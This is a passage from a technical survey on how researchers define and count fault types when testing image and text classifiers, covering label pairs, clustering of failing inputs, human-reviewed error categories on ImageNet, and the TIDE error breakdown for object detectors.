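| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 200 | 39,800 | 54.8% | 446 |

Liu and colleagues report that their method improved fault diversity by 17.5% to 37.6% overall compared with other methods. In their CIFAR-100 example, however, it found 374 fault types, only about 4% more than the 360 found by DeepGini, the strongest competing method.

The meaning of the count also changes as the number of classes grows. On Tiny ImageNet, at least 446 of the 500 images must have been failures with different label pairs, so counting types there is almost the same as counting failures. On MNIST, a network with 99.2% accuracy fails on only about 80 of the 10,000 test images, which limits how many types any method can find. Versions of the method without one or both of its refinements found 41 or 42 types there, so the count hardly differed between them.

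### Errors between whole classes

A label pair counts as covered after a single failure, but one misclassified image is weak evidence that the network has a problem with those two classes. Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, look at error rates for whole classes instead. A confusion error means that the network often mistakes two classes for each other. Suppose it labels 12% of 4s as 9 and 6% of 9s as 4. The confusion between the two digits is the average, 9%, which would stand out if most pairs were below 1%. Under the label-pair definition, the same mistakes are two fault types, 4 → 9 and 9 → 4, and each would count just as much if it had happened only once.

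A bias error involves three classes: the network confuses one class with a third much more often than it confuses a second class with that third. If it confuses 4s and 9s 9% of the time but 7s and 9s only 1% of the time, the difference is 8 percentage points. This matters little for digits, but where the classes describe people, or things associated with one group of people, it can mean that some users get far more wrong answers than others. No single failing image reveals this. Tian and colleagues' tool, DeepInspect, looks for both confusion and bias errors by recording how often each neuron responds to the images of each class. Two classes that activate nearly the same neurons are candidates for confusion.

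Entropy is a simpler way to take frequency into account. It measures how evenly the failures are spread over the wrongly predicted labels:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of failures that ended up with a given wrong label. Among the twelve digits, five failures ended up as 9, four as 1, two as 4 and one as 8, which gives an entropy of 1.78 bits. The highest possible value for four labels is 2 bits, when each has the same share. If nine of the twelve had ended up as 9 and one each as 1, 4 and 8, the entropy would fall to 1.21, although the number of label pairs could still be four. Entropy over predicted labels has a gap of its own because it ignores the true label. A 4 called 9 and a 7 called 9 look the same to it, so it works better as a companion to the type count than as a replacement.

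### Pairs and causes

The type count and the class-level rates describe the network's answers but not the reasons for them, which the tester usually wants. Among the twelve digits, the pair 4 → 9 already has two causes. Huang and colleagues' altered images show the same problem on a larger scale. A ResNet-20 network got 14.8% of CIFAR-10 images wrong after a shift and 66.3% after a blur, so the two alterations affect it differently. But a cat that it calls a dog has the same fault type after either alteration. A developer who reads "cat → dog" in a report can't tell whether to collect images of off-centre cats or blurred ones.

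One cause can also produce many pairs of true and wrong labels. A network that handles blur badly will confuse cats with dogs, trucks with cars and deer with horses, and the report will list these as separate types. The next section covers grouping failures by image similarity, which is meant to avoid both problems.

The number of possible types depends on the number of classes, not on how many weaknesses the network has. A network that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable has only two possible types. Two well-chosen failures cover both, even if the network fails on sarcasm, double negatives and foreign words for three unrelated reasons. Liu and colleagues included such a task in their experiments, along with a four-class news task that allows 12 types, but left both out of their table of type counts. A classifier with 1,000 classes allows 999,000 types. A set of 50,000 test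 images could cover at most about 5% of them, and only if the network got every image wrong and no two errors were of the same type. Every type counts equally, so mistaking one breed of terrier for another counts as much as mistaking a terrier for a fire engine.

Some networks have no classes, so their failures have no wrong label to pair with the true one. When a network predicts a number, such as a steering angle, *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) counts a failure whenever the prediction is off by more than a set threshold. Liu and colleagues also tried their method on two language models, treating an output as a failure if it overlapped too little with a reference text. They could rank the tests this way, but they had no fault types to count.

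Wrong labels distort the count of fault types more than they distort accuracy. If ten of MNIST's 10,000 test labels are wrong and the network reads all ten digits correctly, accuracy drops by a tenth of a percentage point, but those ten would be about an eighth of all failures for the LeNet-5 in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A labeling mistake can pair any two digits, and one image is enough to add a type, so the ten could easily add types for pairs that the network never really confuses. Altered images carry the same risk. Huang and colleagues concede that blur is very destructive to CIFAR-10's tiny pictures. If a blurred frog is unrecognizable, "frog → bird" reflects the blur rather than a fault in the network, and a method that tends to select such images will count more types as a result.

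### Why researchers keep using it

The label pair still has advantages that few other definitions match. Anyone with the true labels and the predictions can count the pairs in one pass, without inspecting the network or the images. The count has no settings to adjust, so two researchers with the same labels and predictions will get the same number, whereas their counts of failure clusters could differ. But a ratio based on this exact count can still be wrong, as the scores above 1 in Rahman and Eisty's table show. Coverage rates can also be compared only within one pool of images, because they depend on which types the pool contains.

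Recent papers differ on whether to report label pairs. Liu and colleagues still did in 2026, while *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* measures fault detection only by the number of failures and the number of failure clusters. For a classifier with around ten classes and reliable labels, label pairs are a sensible first way to sort failures, because they quickly show whether a set of tests keeps triggering the same confusion. When many failures share a pair, someone still has to look at the images to find out what else they have in common.

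## Types defined by clusters of similar failing inputs

Looking at the images behind each label pair takes time, and a network tested on 100,000 images can fail on thousands of them. Several research groups therefore use an algorithm to do the first round of sorting by clustering failing inputs with similar features. They treat each failure cluster as a fault type. Since they don't have to list the types in advance, they can find weaknesses that no one thought to look for.

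### Grouping failures by heatmap

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) presented HUDD, an early method of this kind, in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. They developed it with IEE, a company that makes sensors for car interiors. One of IEE's networks sorts pictures of a driver's eye into eight gaze directions, such as top left or bottom center. Car safety standards require engineers to identify the situations in which a component may be unsafe, and an accuracy figure doesn't show what those situations are.

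HUDD compares failures by their heatmaps, which record how much each neuron contributed to the network's answer. It passes the output score backwards through the layers, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8, and two neurons in the layer below contributed 3 and 1 to its activation, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. In a heatmap of the pixels, the pupil and part of the eyelid might stand out. HUDD mostly uses heatmaps of inner layers, where the background of the image matters less.

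HUDD measures the distance between the heatmaps of every pair of failing images. Each image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the spread within clusters. HUDD picks the number of clusters beyond which further splitting brings little gain. It repeats this for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

The gaze network was 96% accurate on 132,630 simulated test images, with 5,371 failures. HUDD sorted the failures into 16 clusters, so an engineer who views five images from each sees 80, or 1.5% of the failures. Fahmy and colleagues describe five of the clusters. In two of them, the pupil is barely visible. In two others, the gaze is close to the boundary between two directions. In the fifth, the eye looks straight ahead, which the network has no category for because its eight directions form a ring around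 the center. It labels some of these images top center and others top left.

Sorting the failures by wrong label would split the straight-ahead images into several types, although they have one cause. It would also mix some of them with images from a boundary cluster, which the network labels top center for a different reason. More training images may help with gazes near a boundary, but engineers need to add a ninth category to fix the straight-ahead failures.

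Because the images came from a simulator, Fahmy and colleagues could compare the clusters with the settings that produced each image, such as gaze angle, eyelid opening and head position. In every gaze cluster, at least one setting had a variance no more than half its variance among all the failures. This is easy to satisfy with 13 settings to choose from. A stricter check also required that the setting be one known to cause trouble, and that the cluster's average lie close to a troublesome value, such as a boundary between two gaze directions. For gaze, 13 of 15 clusters passed, compared with 15 of 17 for head position and 8 of 14 for a drowsiness detector. (The study counts 15 gaze clusters here and 16 elsewhere.) Even this check is fairly loose, because "close" meant within a quarter of the distance between two boundaries, and half of all possible gaze angles are that close to a boundary.

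Some clusters that failed the check were still informative. In two of the head-position clusters, the faces showed white teeth, which stand out in grey images and did not appear in the training images. Teeth were not on the list of troublesome settings, and the researchers noticed them only by looking at the clusters.

HUDD also uses its clusters to choose new images for retraining. On six networks, accuracy was 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points higher than when the same number of images were labelled without using the clusters. The gain is small, so the case for HUDD depends mostly on whether the clusters explain the failures.

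### From failing images to a count of faults

HUDD needs access to a network's inner layers, and its purpose is explanation. Aghababaeyan and colleagues wanted to count faults, so that they could compare sets of tests by how many different faults each one reveals. Their pipeline, which produced the 85 clusters described in the first section, works as follows:

1. Run the network on its training and test images and keep every image it gets wrong. The training images supply extra failures, which make groups easier to find.
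2. Pass each failing image through VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs. One of its late layers gives 512 numbers that describe the image's shapes, colours and so on. Rescale each of these features to run from 0 to 1.
3. Add two more numbers, the true label and the wrong label, for a total of 514.
4. Reduce the 514 numbers to far fewer with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring images close together. With 514 dimensions the images lie so far apart that dense regions are hard to find.
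5. Run HDBSCAN, an algorithm that treats dense regions as clusters and leaves images in sparse regions unassigned. It doesn't need to know the number of clusters beforehand.
6. Discard the unassigned images, which the researchers call noisy, and count each cluster as one fault.

A set of tests then scores one point for every cluster that contains at least one of its failures, so ten failures from the same cluster count as one fault. Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran the pipeline on six combinations of data set and network:

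| Data set and network | Accuracy | Failures, training and test | Unassigned test failures | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 87.85% | 9,270 | 58 | 85 |
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 84.5% | 11,296 | 72 | 137 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 88% | 6,793 | 101 | 141 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 88% | 3,160 | 213 | 147 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 86% | 3,575 | 78 | 177 |
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 82.93% | 2,880 | 56 | 187 |

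The number of clusters did not increase with the number of failures. The 12-layer network had the fewest failures but the most clusters, with about 15 failures per cluster, compared with about 109 for LeNet-5 on MNIST. The 12-layer network may have more weaknesses, but some of the difference between 85 and 187 clusters may come from the images. Photographs of animals and vehicles vary more than handwritten digits, and VGG-16's features reflect that variety whichever network is being tested.

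Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked whether failure clusters simply reflect how all the images group together. They clustered the whole test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, including the images the models classified correctly, and drew random samples of 100 to 400 images. Samples that covered more of the test-set clusters did not reveal more failure clusters.

Treating the number of clusters as the number of faults depends on four assumptions:

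- The features describe whatever made the network fail.
- Failures in the same cluster have the same cause.
- Failures in different clusters have different causes.
- The number of clusters depends on the network's weaknesses more than on the settings of the algorithms.

### Planted causes

These assumptions are hard to check because nobody knows the true causes of ordinary failures. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, therefore created failures with known causes. They took images that a network handled correctly and altered them so that it failed. They drew a mask, a hand or sunglasses over a driver's face in some images and placed an object such as a washing machine on the back seat of a car in others. They also blurred, darkened and shrank images and added random noise. Since the network had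 been right before the alteration, the alteration must have caused the failure.

They did this for six networks used in cars, which gave 29 combinations of network and cause, and mixed in some ordinary failures. They then clustered the images with 99 pipelines, which differed in how they extracted features, reduced them and grouped the images. They measured the purity of each cluster, which is the largest share of its images that have the same planted cause. For example, a cluster of nine blurred images and one dark one has a purity of 90%. They also measured which causes each pipeline covered. A pipeline covers a cause if at least 90% of the images in some cluster have that cause.

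The pipeline that Attaoui and colleagues recommend combines VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN, a close relative of HDBSCAN. Its clusters had an average purity of 94.3%, and they covered 28 of the 29 causes, or 96.7% when averaged over the networks. A pipeline using features from ResNet-50 had slightly higher purity, at 94.9%, and one using features from Inception-V3 covered all 29 causes.

Pipelines based on heatmaps, including HUDD's, generally produced less pure clusters. Attaoui and colleagues think this is because blur, noise and darkness affect the whole image, while heatmaps mostly show which parts of it influenced the network's output. Two blurred faces, one with a shadow on the mouth and the other on the eyes, may have quite different heatmaps and end up in different clusters.

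These results are good evidence that clusters can pick out a shared cause when it is plainly visible, but ordinary causes are often subtler. For three of the networks, Attaoui and colleagues could guess at the causes of ordinary failures from the simulator's settings, and in that test the recommended pipeline's purity was 87%. A HUDD-based pipeline had the purest clusters, at 92%, but covered fewer of the causes. The recommended pipeline covered every planted cause that accounted for more than 18% of a network's failures, but only 85% of the less common ones, and no pipeline did well on causes that accounted for less than 5% of failures.

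The same experiment is evidence against the assumption that different clusters have different causes. The recommended pipeline made 174 clusters for the 28 causes it covered, about six per cause. For the head-position network, it made 77 clusters for eight causes. One pipeline that used HDBSCAN, the algorithm Aghababaeyan and colleagues chose, made almost 12 clusters per cause. Some pipelines that used K-means, a simpler algorithm, made little more than one cluster per cause, but the best of these missed nine of the 29 causes.

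Attaoui and colleagues consider the extra clusters a minor problem because an engineer can flip through a cluster's images in an animation and quickly see that it is another group of blurred faces. That is reasonable for finding causes, but if the aim is to count faults, a set of tests could get credit for six faults after finding one weakness. Blurred faces turned left and blurred faces turned right could still be two faults if the network fails on them for separate reasons. The planted causes can't settle this, because they show only what Attaoui and colleagues did to the images, not what went wrong inside the network.

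### Retraining on one cluster

Aghababaeyan and colleagues worked with ordinary failures, so they tested their clusters indirectly. If the failures in a cluster share a cause, training the network on some of them should correct most of the others and far fewer failures in other clusters. For each of the ten largest clusters of each CIFAR-10 network, they retrained the network on the original training images plus a random 85% of the cluster, then tested it on the other 15%. They did this five times per cluster with different random splits. The original network's accuracy on the test images from each cluster was zero.

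After retraining, the 12-layer network classified 66.64% of the held-out images correctly, compared with 27.74% of the images in other clusters. The figures for ResNet-20 were 69% and 29.80%. (The ten results listed for the 12-layer network average 64.6%, so the published 66.64% is probably an error.) The gap appears for all 20 clusters, the lowest of which reached 55%, so the clusters are not arbitrary groups.

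It is less clear whether the images in a cluster fail for the same reason. They are similar by construction, and a network generally gives similar images the same label. If a developer adds 85% of a group of similar-looking cats, correctly labelled, to the training data, the network will probably get most of the remaining 15% right too, regardless of why it had called them dogs. The experiment would therefore give much the same result if the clusters were only groups of similar-looking images. A better test would compare each cluster with an equally tight group of failures that spans two clusters. If a network retrained on part of that group did just as well on the rest, the boundary between the clusters would mean little.

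The two label features make the result harder to interpret. A cluster of cats labelled as dogs is easier to form when both labels are among the features, and retraining on it pushes the network to predict "cat" more often, which corrects other cats labelled as dogs. All six networks in the table have ten classes and therefore 90 possible label pairs, and LeNet-5 has 85 clusters on MNIST. The similar numbers may be a coincidence, but they would also be expected if the clusters were largely label pairs. A simple test would be to retrain on 85% of all the cats labelled as dogs, regardless of what they look like, and measure how many of the rest the network then classifies correctly. If the share is close to 67%, the image features add little.

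The label features can also bring back the problem that clustering is supposed to solve. Among the twelve failing digits in the first section, two thin 4s were classified as 9s and four thin 7s as 1s. Their strokes are similar but their labels differ, so whether they fall in the same cluster depends on how much weight the labels have among the 514 numbers. Storing each label as a single number also makes class 3 closer to class 4 than to class 9, although the numbering is arbitrary in a data set of photographs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that the labels add information about how the network misbehaves, which should produce clusters that better reflect common causes.

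Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that the other clusters also improved because fixing one fault may partly fix related ones. But the improvement was nearly the same whichever cluster they used for retraining, between 27.1% and 28.6% for the 12-layer network and between 28% and 31% for ResNet-20. Averaging over many clusters would hide some variation, but such steady figures could also mean that any further training corrects about this many borderline images. Retraining on the original images alone would show how much of the improvement doesn't depend on the added failures.

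Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) repeated the check on generated inputs in *GIST*, a method for reusing one network's tests on another. They extracted features with the network being tested instead of VGG-16, because they wanted that network's own fault types and because VGG-16 can't process text. One generator made tiny changes to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images. Another altered images inside a generative model, using the method of Dunn and colleagues. A third replaced words in film reviews, which the networks classified as positive or negative. For each generator, Tambon and colleagues retrained two networks on the five largest clusters, with three random splits per cluster. The table gives the average over the five clusters.

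| Generator | Network | Accuracy, same cluster | Accuracy, other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels | DenseNet | 86% | 9% |
| Changed pixels | VGG-19 | 66% | 10% |
| Generative model | PreResNet | 51% | 7% |
| Generative model | VGG-16 | 57% | 9% |
| Replaced words | RoBERTa | 95% | 33% |
| Replaced words | DistilBERT | 91% | 40% |

The gap appears again with all three generators, though the generative model's clusters were uneven. For PreResNet, accuracy on the held-out images ranged from 33% to 94% across clusters. Tambon and colleagues point out that the generative model changes features of the image rather than single pixels, so its outputs differ more from each other and are harder to cluster. They suspect that the high figures for other clusters of film reviews come from having only two classes, where any change to a wrong answer corrects it.

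The pixel results may be inflated. All the networks' tests started from the same images, and Tambon and colleagues clustered together tests made for as many as 40 other networks. A cluster may therefore contain dozens of nearly identical copies of one photograph. If the random split puts some copies in the 85% and others in the 15%, the network retrains on near-copies of the held-out images. Tambon and colleagues discuss the shared starting images only as a reason why retraining might improve other clusters. Keeping all the copies of a photograph on the same side of the split would remove the problem.

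### How far to trust the count

Even if every cluster had a single cause, the number of clusters would depend on the researchers' choices. Six similar failing images count as a fault if HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size is five, but as noise if it is ten. UMAP also has settings for how many neighbours to consider and how tightly to pack points. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried more than 500 combinations of settings for each network and kept the one that scored best on two measures of cluster quality. They also inspected the clusters' features by eye and found a shared pattern within most clusters.

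One of the two measures is the silhouette score. For a single image it is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other images in its cluster and b is the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. An image with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75. The average scores for the six networks' clusters ranged from 0.64 to 0.75, so the clusters were fairly well separated. But clusters can be well separated because their images look different, even if the network failed on them for the same reason. Two clustering settings with almost equal scores might also give quite different numbers of clusters.

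This matters a great deal when comparing networks or results from different papers, but less when comparing two sets of tests on one network, because both sets are measured against the same clusters. The table above, for example, does not show that ResNet-20 has about twice as many faults as LeNet-5.

Discarding the unassigned images, which made up only 3 to 9% of the test failures, also lowers the fault count, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that tests should above all find the faults that cause frequent failures. That is sensible for a phone app that sorts holiday photos. Fahmy and colleagues, who work on cars, wanted clusters because they can bring out rare but dangerous situations, such as a driver whose head is turned so far that one eye is barely visible. Aghababaeyan and colleagues' approach treats a single strange failure as noise, but a safety engineer might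 want to look at it first.

The networks were weak, with accuracies from 83% to 88%, whereas the LeNet-5 in Liu and colleagues' experiments reached 99.2% on MNIST. That LeNet-5's roughly 80 failures covered at least 41 label pairs, or about two failures per pair, which leaves few dense regions to find. A pipeline that works on a weak network might therefore leave most failures unassigned in the accurate networks that people deploy. Aghababaeyan and colleagues chose popular data sets and several network designs so that their results would generalize, but they did not test networks with such high accuracy.

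The ten clusters they retrained on were also the largest out of 187 for one network and 177 for the other. This choice was practical, because an average cluster of the 12-layer network has about 15 images, which would leave only two in its held-out part, and retraining takes a lot of computation. But large clusters are probably the most likely to behave well, and most of the clusters are small.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues write that their experiments validate the clusters "only indirectly", and they call for research into alternatives. They defend the clusters mainly by arguing that counting failures is worse. They add that if the clusters are a poor estimate of the faults, the relationships they found between faults and other measures are probably stronger in reality than in their data. That holds if the errors in the estimate are random. But if the clusters depend on the appearance of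 the images more than the network's weaknesses do, any measure based on appearance will seem better at finding faults than it is.

### Regions of the whole input space

These methods all start with failures. *TopoMap*, by De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, instead clusters all inputs, including those the network gets right, and then locates the failures among them. The map does not depend on the network, so a tester can use it for several networks or successive versions of one, and can place new inputs on it as they arrive. The map also shows regions with few inputs, which clusters of failures alone can't reveal.

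TopoMap first reduces each input to a shorter list of numbers and then clusters the results, trying a range of combinations of methods for the two steps. Some clustering algorithms need the number of clusters set in advance. For these, TopoMap starts with one cluster per class, so ten for digits, and labels each cluster with the most common true label among its training images. It then uses the clusters as a crude classifier, so a test image that falls in a cluster labeled 7 is classified as a 7. TopoMap adds ten clusters at a time until the accuracy of this classifier has nearly stopped rising, on the assumption that further splitting would only separate images by irrelevant details.

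To choose among the maps, TopoMap trains a new network to predict which cluster each input belongs to. If the network can learn to tell two clusters apart, they must differ in some recognizable way. For each pair of clusters, TopoMap averages the network's accuracy on the two, so both count equally whatever their size. If the network recognizes 18 of 20 test images from one cluster and 5 of 10 from another, the average of 90% and 50% is 70%, whereas ordinary accuracy would be 23 out of 30, or 77%. TopoMap scores each map by its lowest pair accuracy and keeps the map with the highest score.

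De Vita and colleagues tested the maps on six data sets, including digits, speech, news articles and steering angles, using DeepCrime's mutants, the deliberately faulty networks described in the second section. For each mutant, they identified the inputs that it got wrong more often than the original network did. They ranked the clusters by their share of these inputs, then added clusters from the top of the ranking until the tests detected the mutant. On average, 9% of the inputs were enough, while a random selection of the same size detected the mutant only 65% of the time. For the steering network, one to five clusters were enough to detect each mutant.

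This suggests that a mistake in development often leads to failures concentrated in a few regions, which the label-pair scheme would miss. The comparison with random selection is uneven, though, because De Vita and colleagues ranked the clusters after finding out which inputs the mutant got wrong, which a tester with unlabelled images would not know. Picking the worst clusters in hindsight would beat random selection even if the clusters meant little. Ranking random groups of the same sizes in the same way would show how much of the advantage comes from the map.

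A region full of failures also does not necessarily point to a particular mistake. De Vita and colleagues note that a mistake affecting the whole training process, such as a bad choice of starting weights, may cause failures mainly on inputs that are hard to learn anyway.

TopoMap was also compared on digits with DeepHyperion, a tool that requires people to first define the features that matter, such as brightness and slant. The regions TopoMap selected had a higher share of inputs that exposed the mutants than DeepHyperion's did, by 8 percentage points for mutants that the full test set could detect and 12 points for those it could not. The two maps differed substantially, so each may show weaknesses that the other misses.

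Finally, De Vita and colleagues tested whether people can see the same distinctions as the network used to choose the map. In each task, participants recruited online saw 15 example images from each of two clusters, then sorted 20 new images, ten from each cluster, and rated how arbitrary their choices felt. Each of four questionnaires, two with digits and two with CIFAR-10 photographs, had 15 tasks and about 20 participants. The participants' answers were broadly consistent with the network's, particularly when the images were easy to interpret.

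## Types assigned by human reviewers

Some researchers have human reviewers read a network's failures, write down the kinds of mistake they see, and sort every failure into one of those kinds. The resulting fault types have names, such as "confused two similar breeds" or "lost part of the question", so developers can discuss them and act on them. A clustering algorithm can group similar failures, but it can't name the weakness they share. Researchers also built the catalogue of developers' mistakes by reading, but they read bug reports rather than wrong outputs.

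Most teams build their list of fault types in roughly the same way. A few reviewers read a sample of failures and draft categories. They independently sort some of the same failures, compare results, and rewrite the definitions wherever they disagreed. Then they sort the rest, often dividing them among themselves. If there are too many failures to sort by hand, they write a program or prompt a language model to sort them.

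The comparison step shows whether the categories mean the same thing to different people. A simple percentage of agreement can mislead, because two reviewers who put nearly everything in one category will agree often by luck. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers sort the twelve failing digits from the first section into "thin strokes" and "other". Each puts six digits in each category, and they agree on ten of the twelve. Chance alone would give an agreement of 0.5, so kappa is (0.83 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.67. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than luck. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers.

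### The remaining mistakes on ImageNet

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known review of this kind. It uses the standard ImageNet test, which has 50,000 photographs and 1,000 classes. Each photograph has one official label, but many show several things, so the review used 20,000 photographs for which earlier reviewers had listed every acceptable label. Scored against these labels, a large network that was one of the best at the time was 96.3% accurate, which left 676 apparent mistakes.

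A panel of five reviewed all of them. For 221 images, no earlier reviewer had judged the network's answer, so every panelist judged it, and the group discussed each image on which they disagreed. In one case, the network had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The panel recognised the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis, and found the same car model with the same licence plates, so the answer was right. Few testers would have time for that much work on one image, but the panel found that a single member's evidence changed the outcome fairly often.

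In the end, the panel decided that 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) were correct answers, unclear cases or images with a faulty label. It sorted the other 378 into four categories:

| Category | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: the network confuses two similar classes | A wall clock called a sundial | 64.0% |
| Fine-grained, outside the list: the image shows something that is not among the 1,000 classes, and the network picks a similar class | A chinchilla called a hamster | 14.3% |
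| Spurious correlation: the surroundings suggest an object that is not there | A desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer, called a desktop computer | 13.8% |
| Non-prototypical: the object is an unusual example of its class | An odd-looking stove called a hamper | 7.9% |

The panel also rated severity and called 40.7% of the mistakes major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. For example, the network mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle.

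Sorting the errors by label pair would have been nearly useless to a developer, because it would have produced over two hundred types, most with only one or two errors and none with more than five. The four categories suggest different responses. More training images might help with similar breeds, while handling a chinchilla requires a new class or a network that can decline to answer. But the panel admitted that some images fit more than one category and that judgments of similarity are subjective.

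To avoid repeating such a review for every new network, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program to sort the errors. It tries possible explanations in order of increasing severity and stops at the first that fits. It first accepts answers that are right because two classes overlap or the photograph shows several things. An error is fine-grained if the true and predicted classes belong to the same one of 161 groups that the researchers drew up by hand. It is a spurious correlation if the wrong class often appears in photographs with the true one, as skis do with ski masks. For unusual examples of a class, the program reuses the panel's list. It labels any remaining errors as severe failures without an explanation.

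Peychev and colleagues compared the program with the panel on the same 378 mistakes:

| Panel's category | Mistakes | Program chose the same | Program found no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 242 | 192 | 25 |
| Fine-grained, outside the list | 54 | 20 | 14 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 7 | 23 |
| Non-prototypical | 30 | 12 | 0 |

Where the program offered an explanation, it matched the panel's in 231 of 316 cases, or 73.1%. That is not much more than the 217 cases, or 69%, that a program would have matched by always answering "fine-grained". Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is 0.44. The program and the panel agreed on only 7 of 52 spurious correlations, the type a developer would probably most like to know about. Peychev and colleagues looked at the 85 cases where the explanations differed and thought the panel was clearly right in 32, so the panel is not a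 perfect standard.

They accepted this loss of precision so that they could sort the errors of 962 networks. They found that in more accurate networks, a smaller share of the errors was severe and unexplained. The program is hard to apply to other data because someone must first draw up new groups of similar classes and new lists of acceptable labels.

The networks in both reviews are now outdated, but later work supports the reviews' warning about labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 photographs from scratch. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the photographs showed objects from several classes. The team had expected to write the instructions once, but had to revise them halfway through because questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun.

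Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new labels to examine the 1,892 photographs that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Of those with a settled label, 61% had been mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all the photographs. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and only 11% were correctly labelled photographs of a single object. A reviewer who starts with the failures that every network shares will therefore mostly be sorting labelling errors. Naming the kind of error is harder than judging whether a label is right, and people disagree even about the latter. Guo found that two large relabelling projects gave the same answer for 86% of the photographs.

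### Misplaced boxes and missed objects

An object detector draws boxes around the things in a picture and names each one. It can give a wrong name, put the box in the wrong place, draw two boxes around one object, or miss the object completely, so comparing true and predicted labels doesn't reveal all its failures. People defined the six error types in *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), but a program can assign them from the boxes alone.

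The definitions depend on overlap, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If the correct box is 10 units wide and 10 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 3 units too far to the right, they share 70 square units and cover 130 together, so the overlap is 0.54. A shift of 4 units lowers it to 0.43, and a shift of 9 units to 0.05. TIDE normally counts a box as well placed if its overlap is at least 0.5, and as unrelated to the object if its overlap is below 0.1.

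| Error type | Condition | Simulated repair |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Overlap of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Correct the class |
| Localisation | Overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the right class | Move the box onto the object |
| Both | Overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class | Delete the box |
| Duplicate | Overlap of at least 0.5 with an object of the right class that a more confident box already covers | Delete the box |
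| Background | Overlap of at most 0.1 with every object | Delete the box |
| Missed | An object that the detector did not find, unless a classification or localisation error accounts for it | Leave the object out of the count |

In the example, a box 3 units off is correct and one 4 units off is a localisation error. For a box 9 units off, TIDE records two errors, a background box and a missed object, although the detector may have made only one mistake.

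Counting the errors of each type would treat a hesitant wrong box like a confident one. TIDE instead carries out the repair in the last column for all errors of one type and measures how much the detector's average precision rises. Average precision is a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a detector for finding all the objects with few false alarms and for being most confident when it is right. For a repair o,

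ΔAP_o = AP_o − AP.

Bolya and colleagues repair each fault type separately, starting from the original detector each time. An older toolkit repaired the types one after another, which made those it repaired last look more important than they were. With the new method, the gains do not add up to the gap between the detector's score and a perfect 100. The detector Mask R-CNN scores 61.7, and its six gains add 22.0, for a total of only 83.7, because repairing several types together helps more than the separate repairs combined.

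The results also depend on the threshold. These are the gains in points from repairing each type for that detector, on a large collection of everyday photographs called COCO:

| Error type repaired | Overlap of 0.5 required | Overlap of 0.7 required | Overlap of 0.9 required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Localisation | 6.2 | 18.1 | 55.1 |
| Both | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Duplicate | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
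| Background | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Missed | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| Score before any repair | 61.7 | 49.7 | 12.0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector's main problem is missed objects. At 0.7, badly placed boxes are by far the main problem, although the boxes themselves are the same. The tester has to choose a threshold that suits the use. Bolya and colleagues point out that a doctor looking for tumours can correct a badly placed box by hand, while a robot that has to grasp something needs the box to be in the right place.

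The names do help developers. One modification to Mask R-CNN, meant to favour accurately drawn outlines, raised its score for outlining objects by only 0.2 points. TIDE's breakdown showed that the modification had reduced localisation error from 9.3 to 7.8, as intended, but that increases in classification, background and missed-object errors had cancelled most of the gain.

As with ImageNet, some errors come from mistakes in the human labels. Bolya and colleagues inspected the detector's 100 most confident localisation errors and 100 most confident background errors, and attributed 30 and 50 of them, respectively, to bad annotations.

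The more serious limitation is that the names describe how the box looks, not which part of the detector caused the error. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) traced missed detections to the detector's internal stages and found that TIDE's localisation errors mostly come from the part that classifies. A detector scores many candidate boxes and keeps those with high scores, so it can discard a well-placed box and keep a badly placed one that scored higher. A developer who read "localisation" and improved the part that positions boxes would usually be working on the wrong component.

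### Steering angles

For a network that steers a car, counting every angle that is off by more than some threshold as a failure gives only one type of failure. A tester can get more types by dividing the correct angles into ranges and recording the direction of each error. "Sharp left, steered too little" is then one type, just as 4 → 9 is for a network that classifies digits. Five ranges and two directions would give ten types.

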